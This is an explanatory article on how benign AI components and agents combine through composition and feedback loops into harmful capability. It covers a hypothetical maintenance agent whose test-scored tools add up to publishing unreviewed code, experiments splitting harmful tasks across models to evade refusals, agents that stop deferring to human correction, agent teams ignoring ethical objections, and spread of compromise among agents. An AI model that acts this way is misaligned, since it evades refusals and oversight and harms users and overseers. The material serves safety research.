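# Feedback loops among AI components that build harmful capability from harmless parts

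## What is a harmful loop made of harmless parts?

Most AI systems in use today combine a trained model with software tools, stored notes, data streams, automatic graders and often other AI systems. Developers usually test each part by itself. In a harmful loop made of harmless parts, every part passes its own test, but the parts together can do serious damage, and the system's output keeps returning as its input, so its ability to do damage can grow. This is a threat model, which describes how harm could happen and has to be checked against the evidence separately.

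### What an AI system consists of

Most AI systems are built around a model, a large neural network trained on text, code, images or other data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Developers increasingly add scaffolding, software that lets a model plan ahead, pursue goals and act on the world. A model with enough scaffolding to carry a task through many steps is an agent.

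An agent usually has tools, which are programs it can call to do things like search files or run code. It may also have skills, which are saved procedures it loads when a task needs them, and a memory, which is stored text that remains after a task ends. A data pipeline collects and filters the data the model will learn from. A grader scores outputs, and it is called a verifier if its score decides which outputs the system keeps. Verifiers are usually test suites or proof checkers. After release, developers often update a system by continual fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected set of data. Bengio and colleagues note that capabilities can accumulate over successive rounds of it. Some of the data used in these rounds is synthetic, meaning that other programs, including AI models, produced it.

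A component here is any separately built or tested part of an AI system, including an agent inside a larger system. A benign part is a component that shows no harmful behaviour and gives no harmful capability when tested alone. This definition depends on the test, so a part may also count as benign because the test was poor.

Developers test components separately for practical reasons. Different developers often carry out different stages of the work, and the firm that trains a model cannot know which tools a customer will attach to it. Component tests also show a developer what to improve next. Testing the whole system is more difficult. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper, Sculley, Holt and colleagues noted that tangled data pipelines require expensive end-to-end tests. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since ten tools make 45 pairs and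 120 triples.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trace the habit of assessing parts separately to older industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly constrained conditions. Engineers there assessed how each part could fail and treated the sum of these assessments as a safety evaluation of the plant. The researchers consider this method unsuitable for systems in which software and people interact freely. They propose studying users and society as well as the software, so the paper only indirectly supports testing combinations of software parts.

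### Composition and feedback

The threat model has two ingredients, which are easily confused. One is composition, the joining of components so that one can use what another produces. Leveson (2011) gives an example in *Engineering a Safer World*. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the descent engines and the spacecraft crashed. Because the legs and the software both met their specifications, Leveson classes the loss as a component interaction accident rather than a component failure accident, in which something breaks.

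In the lander, composition produced an accident, but it can also produce a capability. A conjunctive dependency exists when a capability appears only if two or more others are present together. For example, a burglar needs both an address and the key to it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal proof that two individually correct components can jointly produce such a capability.

The lander had no loop that amplified anything; a false signal passed through it once, in one direction. Feedback, the other ingredient, needs a closed chain in which a component's output returns through other components as its later input. A microphone, an amplifier and a loudspeaker in a village hall form such a chain. If a singer stands too close to the loudspeaker, the microphone picks up the amplified voice, the amplifier strengthens it again, and the loudspeaker plays it back into the room. This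 is positive feedback, because the returning effect pushes in the same direction as the original change. Negative feedback pushes against the change, as an automatic volume control would if it turned the amplifier down whenever the hall got louder.

Positive feedback builds to a howl only when the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop, is above 1. At a gain of 1.2, a sound is about six times as strong after ten trips, while at 0.8 it has fallen to about a tenth. Gain is harder to judge when several loops affect one another. *The Loop-Gain Matrix* (2026) shows that in financial markets, measuring each loop's gain separately tends to understate the gain of the coupled system. Each of the three devices in the hall would pass a test on its own, and moving the microphone two metres stops the howl without any repairs.

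The worry is about systems that have both composition and feedback. Joining the parts produces a new ability, and the loop stores it, makes the system use it more often and supplies material for the next combination. Without feedback, the new ability may still be dangerous but stays fixed, while feedback alone amplifies something that was already there.

### A software-maintenance agent

In a hypothetical example, a company runs several copies of an agent that repairs faults in its software. The copies work at the same time and share one memory. The parts are connected as follows.

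1. Fault report to script. Someone reports a fault, and the model writes a script to repair it.
2. Script to test. An automatic test suite runs the repaired software and returns a score.
3. Test to tool library. If the score is high enough, the agent saves the script as a tool, with a name and a line on what it does.
4. Run to shared memory. The agent writes a note on what worked and what got in the way, and every copy can read it.
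5. Library and memory to model. At the next fault the model receives the list of tools and the relevant notes, and it builds its new script from them.
6. Runs to fine-tuning. Each week a data pipeline gathers the high-scoring runs, the company fine-tunes the model on them, and the new model takes over.

Connection 5 closes a fast loop that can run many times a day. Connection 6 closes a slow retraining loop, in which a model's outputs become part of the data or rewards used to train the same model or a successor. This agent is a self-evolving agent, meaning one that changes its own model, memory, tools or workflow based on its results.

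Suppose one saved tool fetches the release password, because a test has to install the finished product. Another starts the approval service in a trial mode that accepts every change, so tests don't have to wait for a human. A third copies a new version to many machines at once. Each tool is sensible, and a reviewer who ran it alone would probably approve it. But an agent with all three can send every customer of the company code that no human has read, even though nobody asked for that ability.

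The loops then reinforce the use of the three tools. Runs that use them finish sooner, and they score well because the test measures only whether the software works. The notes come to include recommendations for the tools. The pipeline selects these runs for training, so next week's model uses the same tools earlier and builds others on top of them. The table gives the remaining terms and shows where each fits in the example.

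| Term | Meaning | In the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Everything a set of capabilities can reach after all possible combinations | All that the present tools allow, including uses nobody has tried |
| Minimal unsafe set | A set of capabilities that reaches a forbidden one, and no longer does so without any one of its members | The password, approval and copying tools |
| Spectral radius | The largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of influences among components; above one, a linear system's disturbances grow | A single figure for the growth of the fast and slow loops taken together |
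| Capability ratchet | The tendency of an agent's stock of tools and skills to grow and rarely shrink | The agent saves tools daily and deletes few |
| Provenance | The record of where a piece of data, memory or code came from | A tag on each tool that names the run behind it |
| Cut set | A set of connections whose removal breaks every path to a given harm | Connections 5 and 6 together; cutting 5 alone leaves the path through fine-tuning open |

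### What the threat model leaves out

A single faulty component, such as a virus slipped into the agent's tool library, can also do harm, but a good enough inspection of that tool would find the virus, and the company could delete it. An inspector who checked the password, approval and copying tools one by one would find nothing wrong, because each is harmless on its own.

Errors can also travel down a chain without returning. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, treat such cascades separately from feedback loops: a minor defect in a widely used model can spread into the many products built on it and never come back to the model. One of their examples does become a loop, because power outages cause internet outages, which cause further power outages. In the maintenance agent, a wrong note that misleads five copies is a chain, which becomes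 a loop if the copies write the mistake back into the shared memory.

A person can deliberately assemble harmless parts, such as by asking a model for one piece at a time and joining the pieces by hand. This is also composition, but the person selects the parts, and a defender can look for signs of intent in the requests. In the maintenance agent, the parts are selected by test score. The two cases can overlap in practice, since an attacker might plant one note in the memory and let the loop assemble the rest.

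Finally, some loops only make a model worse. Kolt and colleagues report that training on large amounts of synthetic data can sometimes degrade models. A degraded model will often be less able to do harm, though it may cause some by doing its ordinary work badly. They also report that synthetic data was central to reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which are trained to work through problems in steps. So the presence of a retraining loop isn't enough to tell whether capability will rise or fall.

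### Ability and tendency

A harmful capability is a whole system's ability to cause a specified serious harm, whether or not it tends to do so. A system's disposition is what it tends to do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) list examples of dangerous capabilities: enabling a non-expert to design and make biological or chemical weapons, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They write that a system with both "the ability and the propensity" to deceive becomes very hard to control.

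A system built for a harmless purpose can have a harmful capability. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers set a narrow drug-discovery system to find the most toxic molecules it could. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. These were predictions, not synthesized molecules, but producing them required only a change of task for a tool designed to find medicines.

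Evaluators measure a capability by pushing the system to do its best at the dangerous task, and a disposition by counting how often the system misbehaves under ordinary conditions. In the maintenance agent, saving a tool mainly changes what the system can do, while fine-tuning on high-scoring runs changes what it tends to do and may also teach it something new.

This matters because much of the evidence on loops concerns disposition. Experimenters alter an agent's memory or training data and count its harmful actions before and after. A higher count shows that the system has become more likely to act harmfully, but it may have been capable of doing so all along. A count of zero is weak evidence that the capability is absent, especially since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before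 release.

### Where the idea comes from

The engineering side of the idea grew out of industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises his argument that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will suffer accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions between components. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* adds that precautions themselves bring complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the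 flow of coolant to the core, which partly melted.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's diagnosis but not his pessimism. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can also simplify a design, remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for example, stays safe by dividing the sky into sectors and strictly limiting what passes between them. Dulac and colleagues also point out that Perrow had failures in mind, but components that work properly can interact unsafely too.

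Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system. She considers it meaningless to discuss a valve's safety without saying which plant it is in. She treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller needs a goal, a means of acting, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. The maintenance agent's owners cannot adequately observe its state, because they see test scores but have no instrument for detecting which tools the agent has begun to use together.

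Feedback loops entered the discussion of machine learning as a maintenance problem. Sculley and colleagues distinguished direct loops, in which a model influences the choice of its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, if one program picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, improving either one changes how users click on both. Trading models at two unconnected investment firms can also affect each other through the market. Loops are harder to detect when they work slowly or run through "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. The paper was about prediction software, which could not write new tools for itself.

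Kolt and colleagues use complexity theory, starting from Herbert Simon's 1962 description of a complex system as many parts interacting in ways that make the whole hard to infer from them. They point to feedback loops that run through public data used to train later models, human annotators who hand their work to AI, and AI models that evaluate the safety of other AI models. They write that such processes could become rapid and dangerous, especially in interconnected systems. They base this on an analogy with other complex systems and concede that predicting the exact form of these interactions is probably impossible.

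## How can parts that are each safe combine into something dangerous?

Complexity theory gives reasons to expect trouble from interacting parts, but it doesn't tell a developer which parts to keep apart. The first section mentioned a formal proof that two harmless components can jointly produce a harmful capability. That proof rests on a model meant to identify those parts. The model appeared in March 2026 in a preprint, a paper released before journal review. Its only author has a patent interest in the work and describes the underlying mathematics as old. The preprint's theorems are short enough to check by hand, and the central one holds, but three others don't.

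### Capabilities, rules and closure

In the model, each capability is a point. A rule links one or more input points to the points they make possible, and it applies only when all its inputs are present. This structure is a directed hypergraph. An ordinary network diagram, with arrows from one point to another, is the special case where every rule has a single input.

The closure of a set of capabilities is everything a system has once no further rule can fire. To compute it, a program gives each rule a counter set to the number of inputs the rule needs. The program then works through a queue that starts with the capabilities already present, and for each one it subtracts one from the counter of every rule that uses it. When a counter reaches zero, the rule fires and any new outputs join the queue. Each capability joins the queue only once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the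 rule list, and the program can process even a long list quickly.

Two rules are enough to describe the danger in the maintenance agent from the first section. First, the release password and the trial-mode approval tool together let the agent publish a version that no human has approved. Second, that ability and the copying tool together let it send unread code to every customer, which the company forbids. Each rule's counter starts at two. The password lowers the first counter to one and the approval tool lowers it to zero, which adds the ability to publish unapproved versions. This ability and the copying tool then lower the second counter to zero, and the forbidden capability enters the closure. If the agent lacks the password or either tool, the program stops without adding the forbidden capability.

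### The three-point proof

The proof that two safe sets can have an unsafe union needs only three points, u1, u2 and f, and one rule. The point f is forbidden, and the rule is that u1 and u2 together produce it. An agent that has only u1 can't fire the rule, so its closure is just u1. Likewise, the closure of an agent that has only u2 is just u2. Both agents are therefore safe, but if they pool what they have, the rule fires and the closure becomes u1, u2 and f.

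Two agents that are each safe can't become dangerous together if every rule has a single input. Each capability in their combined closure then traces back, through a chain of single steps, to one starting capability that at least one of the agents had. If the chain ends at the dangerous capability f, that agent could already have reached f alone. In symbols, cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), where A and B are the agents' sets of starting capabilities and cl stands for closure.

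So a diagram that records only which component leads to which other component will miss the danger. The preprint's author concedes that a designer can repair the diagram by adding an artificial point that means "both are present", but the designer has to know beforehand which pairs need one. Testing every pair isn't enough either, because a rule that requires three inputs can produce harm even when every pair is safe. In the maintenance agent, any two of the three tools would pass such a test.

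The model also implies that removing a component from a safe set never makes it dangerous, which is true of tools but not of safeguards. If the company deleted its human approval step, the maintenance agent would become more dangerous, but the model can't represent this because its rules can't include an "unless" condition.

### Minimal unsafe sets and the test for a group

The password, approval and copying tools form a minimal unsafe set, because the agent needs all three. A system can have several such sets. If another component could already publish unapproved versions, that component and the copying tool would form a second one.

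A developer can use these sets to test a group of agents by pooling the capabilities of all its members. The group is unsafe if and only if the pool contains at least one minimal unsafe set. If one agent holds the password and the approval tool and another holds the copying tool, each is safe alone, but their pool contains the whole set, so the group fails. The test assumes that every agent can use every other agent's capabilities. This is a worst case, because agents with no channel between them can't pool their capabilities.

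The paper proposes finding all the minimal unsafe sets (unsafe groups of tools that become safe if any one tool is removed) once and checking each new group against the list. The list can be very long. If a forbidden result takes 20 steps and two interchangeable tools exist for each step, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets. The paper also claims that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method for it. This is wrong, because a program can compute the set's closure (everything its tools can produce together) and then compute it again with each member left out in turn. A set of seven tools needs only eight quick computations. Checking a single group doesn't require the list either, since the group's closure shows whether it is unsafe. The list is useful mainly for deciding which tool to remove.

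### Two claims that fail on the preprint's own example

The paper's claim that additions to a system have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, fails in the three-point example. Diminishing returns mean that a capability never adds more to a larger set than it would have added to a smaller one. Starting from nothing, u1 alone adds one capability and u2 alone adds one, so together they should add at most two, but they add three. The second ingredient adds two capabilities instead of one once the first is in place, which is also why the two safe agents become unsafe together. The claim holds when every rule has a single input, but then combining safe agents doesn't create this danger.

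The error undermines a guarantee that the author derives from it. Under diminishing returns, a greedy search, which adds whichever capability unlocks the most at each step, achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible result. But suppose two capabilities unlock nothing separately and a hundred others together, while two more unlock one each. A greedy search limited to two additions picks the second pair and ends with four capabilities, whereas the best choice, the first pair, gives 102.

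The other error concerns the author's "near-miss frontier", the set of capabilities that would each supply a rule's only missing input. According to a lemma, every safe addition to a system lies on this frontier. In the three-point example, a system that starts with nothing lacks both inputs of the only rule, so its frontier is empty, yet it can safely acquire u1. The proof omits the case where a capability joins a closure without completing any rule. Once the system has u1, the method detects that u2 would be dangerous, but an audit at the start would have found an empty frontier. The author's full audit also ranks capabilities by how much they unlock, but u1 would come last because it unlocks nothing by itself.

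The revised preprint addresses reviewers' concerns about its data and mentions a corrected claim about efficiency, but it keeps both statements. The three-point proof and the group test don't depend on them. The statements matter to anyone who wants to audit a system with closures, because the combinations that the greedy search and the frontier miss are the ones the model was meant to find.

### How common conjunctive dependencies are

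The author also looked for conjunctive dependencies in 900 recorded runs from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench, in which AI models use several tools to complete a task. The author reports at least one such dependency in 42.6 per cent of the runs (47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench).

TaskBench comes with human-checked diagrams of which tools depend on which. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies from the runs, and two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand. Their labels agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but this measures only their agreement with each other, so the program could still have counted too many or too few dependencies. The author acknowledges this and plans to repeat the analysis on two more collections, but the preprint has no results for them yet.

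Most of the dependencies are ordinary, such as a travel tool's need for both a flight number and a payment method. The figure shows that conjunctive rules are common in everyday tool use, so a model without them would describe many systems badly. The figure doesn't measure how many of the combinations are harmful, and the author doesn't claim that any of them caused an incident.

### An experiment on combinations of models

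An earlier experiment provides direct evidence of harm from combinations. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested whether a malicious user could get harmful output more often from two AI models together than from either one alone. One model in each pair was a frontier model, among the most capable of its day, trained to refuse harmful requests. The other was a weaker model that usually complied with such requests but often lacked the skill to carry them out. The user divided each task so that the frontier model saw only harmless requests. A human chose the division for some tasks, and the weaker model generated it for others.

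The tasks included writing code with hidden security flaws (300 cases), writing attack scripts (130 cases) and producing sexually explicit images (300 cases). As controls, the researchers also gave each model the whole task and, where possible, had a single model do all the parts, because dividing a task might help even without a second model. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with the better of the two control results for each model alone.

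| Task and pair of models | Weaker model alone | Frontier model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code: Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Flawed code: Llama 2 13B and Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Flawed code: Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Attack scripts: Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

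The pair in the first row comes closest to the three-point example, since both models nearly always failed alone but together succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time. Mistral 7B already succeeded about a quarter of the time without help, so it was hardly harmless, and the combination only doubled its rate. Pairing a compliant model with a more capable one doesn't always work. The smaller Llama model had the same help from Claude 3 Opus as the larger one but reached only 4 per cent.

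The measurements have weaknesses. A language model wrote the coding tasks, and another, GPT-4, judged the answers. The researchers labelled the images themselves, without knowing which system had made each one. In the test of manipulative political messages, GPT-4 stood in for the human targets. The researchers did not exhaustively try to trick the frontier models directly, so a determined attacker might have done better on some tasks without a second model.

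The percentages are from 2024, and developers have since replaced these models several times. The method has also moved from pairs of different models to groups of agents. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation reviews several cases from the past year in an August 2026 post, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In one, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave the pieces to other copies of Claude. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who found that a monitor fails against such attacks if it reads each agent's record separately.

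The closure model can't describe this case because it leaves out safeguards such as refusals. Copies of one AI model have the same capabilities, so pooling them adds nothing, and under the closure model a group of copies should be exactly as safe as one. But the attackers benefited from dividing the campaign among copies, because each copy received too little information about it to refuse.

Coordination doesn't always make a group of AI agents more capable. Anderson reports an Anthropic test in which a coordinated swarm of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that processed the same amount of text. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where many agents can act before the defenders respond, but he argues this without measurements.

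### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Like refusing a request, corrigibility is a disposition, the willingness of an agent to let a human correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that corrigibility can also disappear when agents are combined.

The starting point is a game with one agent and one human. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide. The human knows the action's true value but sometimes chooses badly. The agent has only an estimate of that value, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the estimate follows a normal distribution and β measures how erratic the human is, the agent prefers to wait as long as |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. An unsure agent waits because the human's knowledge is useful to it. An agent that is confident, or has little trust in the human's judgement, acts or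 switches itself off.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit for waiting is 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other were off. If both campaigns run, agent 1's gets 40 per cent of the budget and agent 2's gets 60 per cent. The table shows the expected gains for agent 1 and agent 2, in that order.

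| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 does better by acting than by waiting, whether agent 2 acts (−0.10 against −0.18) or waits (0.41 against 0.39). If agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10 against 0.03). So both launch their campaigns without asking, even though each would expect to gain about 0.4 if both waited. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money, and acting first removes that option.

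The same formula explains the change. When agent 2 is already acting, agent 1's launch only moves 40 per cent of the budget from one campaign to the other. Agent 1 expects to gain 0.38 from this, somewhat less than before, but its uncertainty has shrunk much more, and the limit for waiting falls from 0.5 to 0.16. Joint action remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, if the 0.48 in both estimates is replaced by any figure between 0.3 and 0.5. This result therefore doesn't depend on the narrow margin, 0.49 to 0.48, by which a lone agent prefers waiting.

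A group of corrigible agents stays corrigible when the values of their actions simply add up, however many agents there are. Agrawal and colleagues show that a small bonus for acting together can break this. With a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action reaches 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that the agents choose at the same moment and can't talk to each other. The researchers note that communication could make the problem better or worse.

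### Organisations of agents

An experiment with language models gave similar results, with some exceptions. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams that ran on the same model. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client in a scenario modelled on enforcement actions by US federal agencies, including one against a bank over discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a treatment policy for intensive care. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. For example, the most viewed news stories were often false, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

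With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, an AI grader scored ethics against the published principles on which Anthropic trains Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap came from outright refusals, which counted as perfectly ethical, but without them it was still 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also scored the single agents higher, at 0.72 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores correlated only moderately with the AI grader's (0.57).

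The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, rarely considered the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents with broader roles objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, an agent that had built a balanced ranking of news stories approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and then gave their approval.

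The tasks put business success and ethics in conflict, so a more effective team could score lower on ethics just by doing its assigned job better. The experiment can't fully separate this effect from a change in disposition, although the ignored objections suggest that some caution was lost within the team.

The effect also depends on the model. When Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the intensive-care task. The gap stayed at 0.14 in the news task because the newer model improved single agents and teams equally. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap, and teams running on the smaller one often failed to send emails in the right format. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Training individual models better can remove most of the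 problem in some settings, but a developer would have to test the team to find out which.

### Does every useful toolset fail the test?

A sceptic could accept the three-point proof and still find it uninformative, because any useful set of tools can be used for some harm. A web browser and an email account are enough for fraud. If the forbidden set includes every conceivable misuse, no useful system is safe, and the theorem can't separate safe systems from dangerous ones. The sceptic is right about the theorem itself, which proves only that safe parts can combine badly. Engineers already knew that from accidents like the Mars lander's, and three invented points can't show how often it happens.

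The model becomes more useful once a developer names a specific harm and writes down the rules. Suppose the maintenance agent has 20 tools, which allow more than a million selections. If the password, approval and copying tools are the only minimal unsafe set, one selection in eight is unsafe. The company can remove any one of the three and safely use any selection of the other 19 tools, or it can keep all 20 and install a shield against that one combination. It could not have identified these options by testing each tool separately or from a general warning about toolsets.

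This depends on having the right rules. People write rules for combinations they have thought of. The preprint's method extracts rules from recorded runs, so it finds only combinations that some agent has already used. If nobody has tried a combination, it has no rule, and the model counts it as safe.

Even with perfect rules, a closure contains no probabilities. If a forbidden result takes three independent steps and each works 90 per cent of the time, 73 per cent of attempts succeed. If each step works 30 per cent of the time, only about 3 per cent succeed, yet the closure is the same. The pairs using the two Llama models differed in how often they succeeded, although the rule "willing model plus skilled model" described both pairs equally well. The author leaves a version with probabilities to future work.

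The closure also leaves out intent. It is the same whether a person chose the parts to do damage, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, or the parts were selected by test score, as with the maintenance agent. The difference matters for oversight, because a company should watch its users in the first case and its tool library in the second. A closure also starts from a fixed set of capabilities, whereas an agent that saves new tools adds to that set with every task.

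## What makes a loop grow instead of dying out?

An agent that saves new tools keeps adding to what it can do, but a change inside such a system doesn't always spread. Suppose copies of a maintenance agent share a memory, and one note in it recommends running the approval service in trial mode. The loop gain is the average number of similar notes that each such note leads the copies to write before someone deletes it. The advice spreads only if the loop gain is above 1.

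### One loop

In a loop with gain g, a disturbance of size x becomes gx after one trip and gᵗx after t trips. When g is above 1, the disturbance doubles every ln 2 / ln g trips, which is about 7 trips at a gain of 1.1 and 70 at 1.01.

A loop with a gain below 1 can still do damage. If a disturbance starts at size x and each trip multiplies it by the gain g, its total over all trips is x + gx + g²x + …, which equals x/(1 − g). That total is ten times the original disturbance at a gain of 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. Loops with gains just above and just below 1 can also look alike for a long time. After ten trips, a disturbance is about 10 per cent larger at a gain of 1.01 and about 10 per cent smaller at 0.99.

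### Several components at once

In the maintenance agent, a disturbance can be present in the notes, the tool library and the model at the same time, and each affects the others. We can represent the size of the disturbance in each component as a vector x, and the influences among the components as a matrix B, so that x(t+1) = Bx(t). The diagonal entries of B are each component's influence on itself, and the other entries are the influences of one component on another. For a single loop, B is one number, g.

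A disturbance that starts in one component spreads to the others over the first few rounds. It usually settles into fixed proportions across the components, and from then on it grows or shrinks by the same factor in every component each round. That factor is the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which B multiplies a disturbance whose proportions it leaves unchanged.

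### Two classes of agent, each stable alone

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives an example in which every part looks safe when measured alone. The paper is about sabotage, in which someone hides a dormant destructive rule in many agents and a later message activates it. The hidden rule is itself harmful, so this isn't a case of harmless parts combining, but the same calculation applies to anything agents can pass to one another, including a useful shortcut.

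The example has two classes of agent. Networked agents can write messages and shared memory. Isolated agents are less connected, but they use some of what the networked agents produce and send some of their output back. On average, one compromised networked agent compromises 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones before someone removes it. One compromised isolated agent compromises 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. A round is one generation of cases, which could take an hour or a month.

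The table starts with 100 compromised networked agents and shows the new cases in each generation, rounded to whole numbers. The last column shows what would happen to the networked agents if nothing passed between the classes.

| Generation | Networked | Isolated | Total | Networked, without links between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 40 | 115 | 75 |
| 2 | 78 | 48 | 126 | 56 |
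| 4 | 93 | 58 | 151 | 32 |
| 8 | 132 | 82 | 215 | 10 |

The problem dies out in both classes without the links. With them, the spectral radius is 1.092, so the total soon grows by about 9 per cent a generation and doubles about every eight generations.

One compromised networked agent leads to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 cases within its own class, counting itself. These four cause 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 cases among the isolated agents. Each of those leads to 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8 cases within its class, counting itself, for a total of about 2.9. These cause 2.9 × 0.55 ≈ 1.6 new cases among the networked agents, so the loop between the classes has a gain of 1.6. The gain is higher than the spectral radius because a full trip round the loop takes several generations.

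The same steps give a general test. Let a and d be the influences within each class, both below 1, and let b and c be the influences between them. The gain of the loop between the classes is bc/((1 − a)(1 − d)), so growth occurs when

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d).

In the example, 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is more than 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. The test follows from the eigenvalues, which are the two solutions of (λ − a)(λ − d) = bc. When a and d are below 1, the larger solution exceeds 1 exactly when (1 − a)(1 − d) < bc.

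Matsuoka then supposes that the operator isolates messages, quarantines imported files, locks the agents' startup settings and removes compromised agents faster. The influences within the classes fall to 0.35 and 0.12 and those between them to 0.08 and 0.10, which lowers the spectral radius to 0.381. None of the four influences has to reach zero for the loop to die out. In the original example, lowering only the influence of isolated agents on networked ones, from 0.55 to 0.34, would be enough.

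Each influence is the product of five factors: how often the agents are in contact, how long a compromised agent stays active, and the probabilities that the message arrives, that it works and that its effect lasts. Halving the time that every compromised agent stays active would therefore halve every number in the matrix and reduce the spectral radius from 1.092 to 0.546. Cutting that time by 9 per cent would be enough to bring the radius just below 1.

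Matsuoka chose all these values for illustration and leaves measuring such a matrix in a test system to future work. The example therefore proves that two stable classes can be unstable together, but not that any real group of agents is unstable.

### Transmission against correction

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built a similar model of false claims that spread among language-model agents, and they compared it with experiments. In each round, an agent that accepts the claim drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. An agent that doesn't accept it reads its neighbours' messages, and each neighbour that accepts the claim persuades it with probability β, the transmission rate. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i accepts the claim, then

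sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The square bracket is the chance that at least one neighbour succeeds.

While few agents accept the claim, this model is approximately linear, with matrix (1 − δ)I + βA. Here I is the identity matrix, and A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. The full matrix's spectral radius is 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the network. The claim spreads at first if βρ(A) > δ, that is, if transmission times the network's spectral radius exceeds the correction rate.

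The network's radius depends on how its agents are connected. With five agents, it is 4 if they all read one another and 2 if four workers exchange messages only with a manager. In a one-way chain it is 0, because no agent's output ever gets back to it.

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in a group of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each network.

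| Network | Radius of the network | Fitted transmission rate | Fitted correction rate | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All read one another | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| Manager and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |

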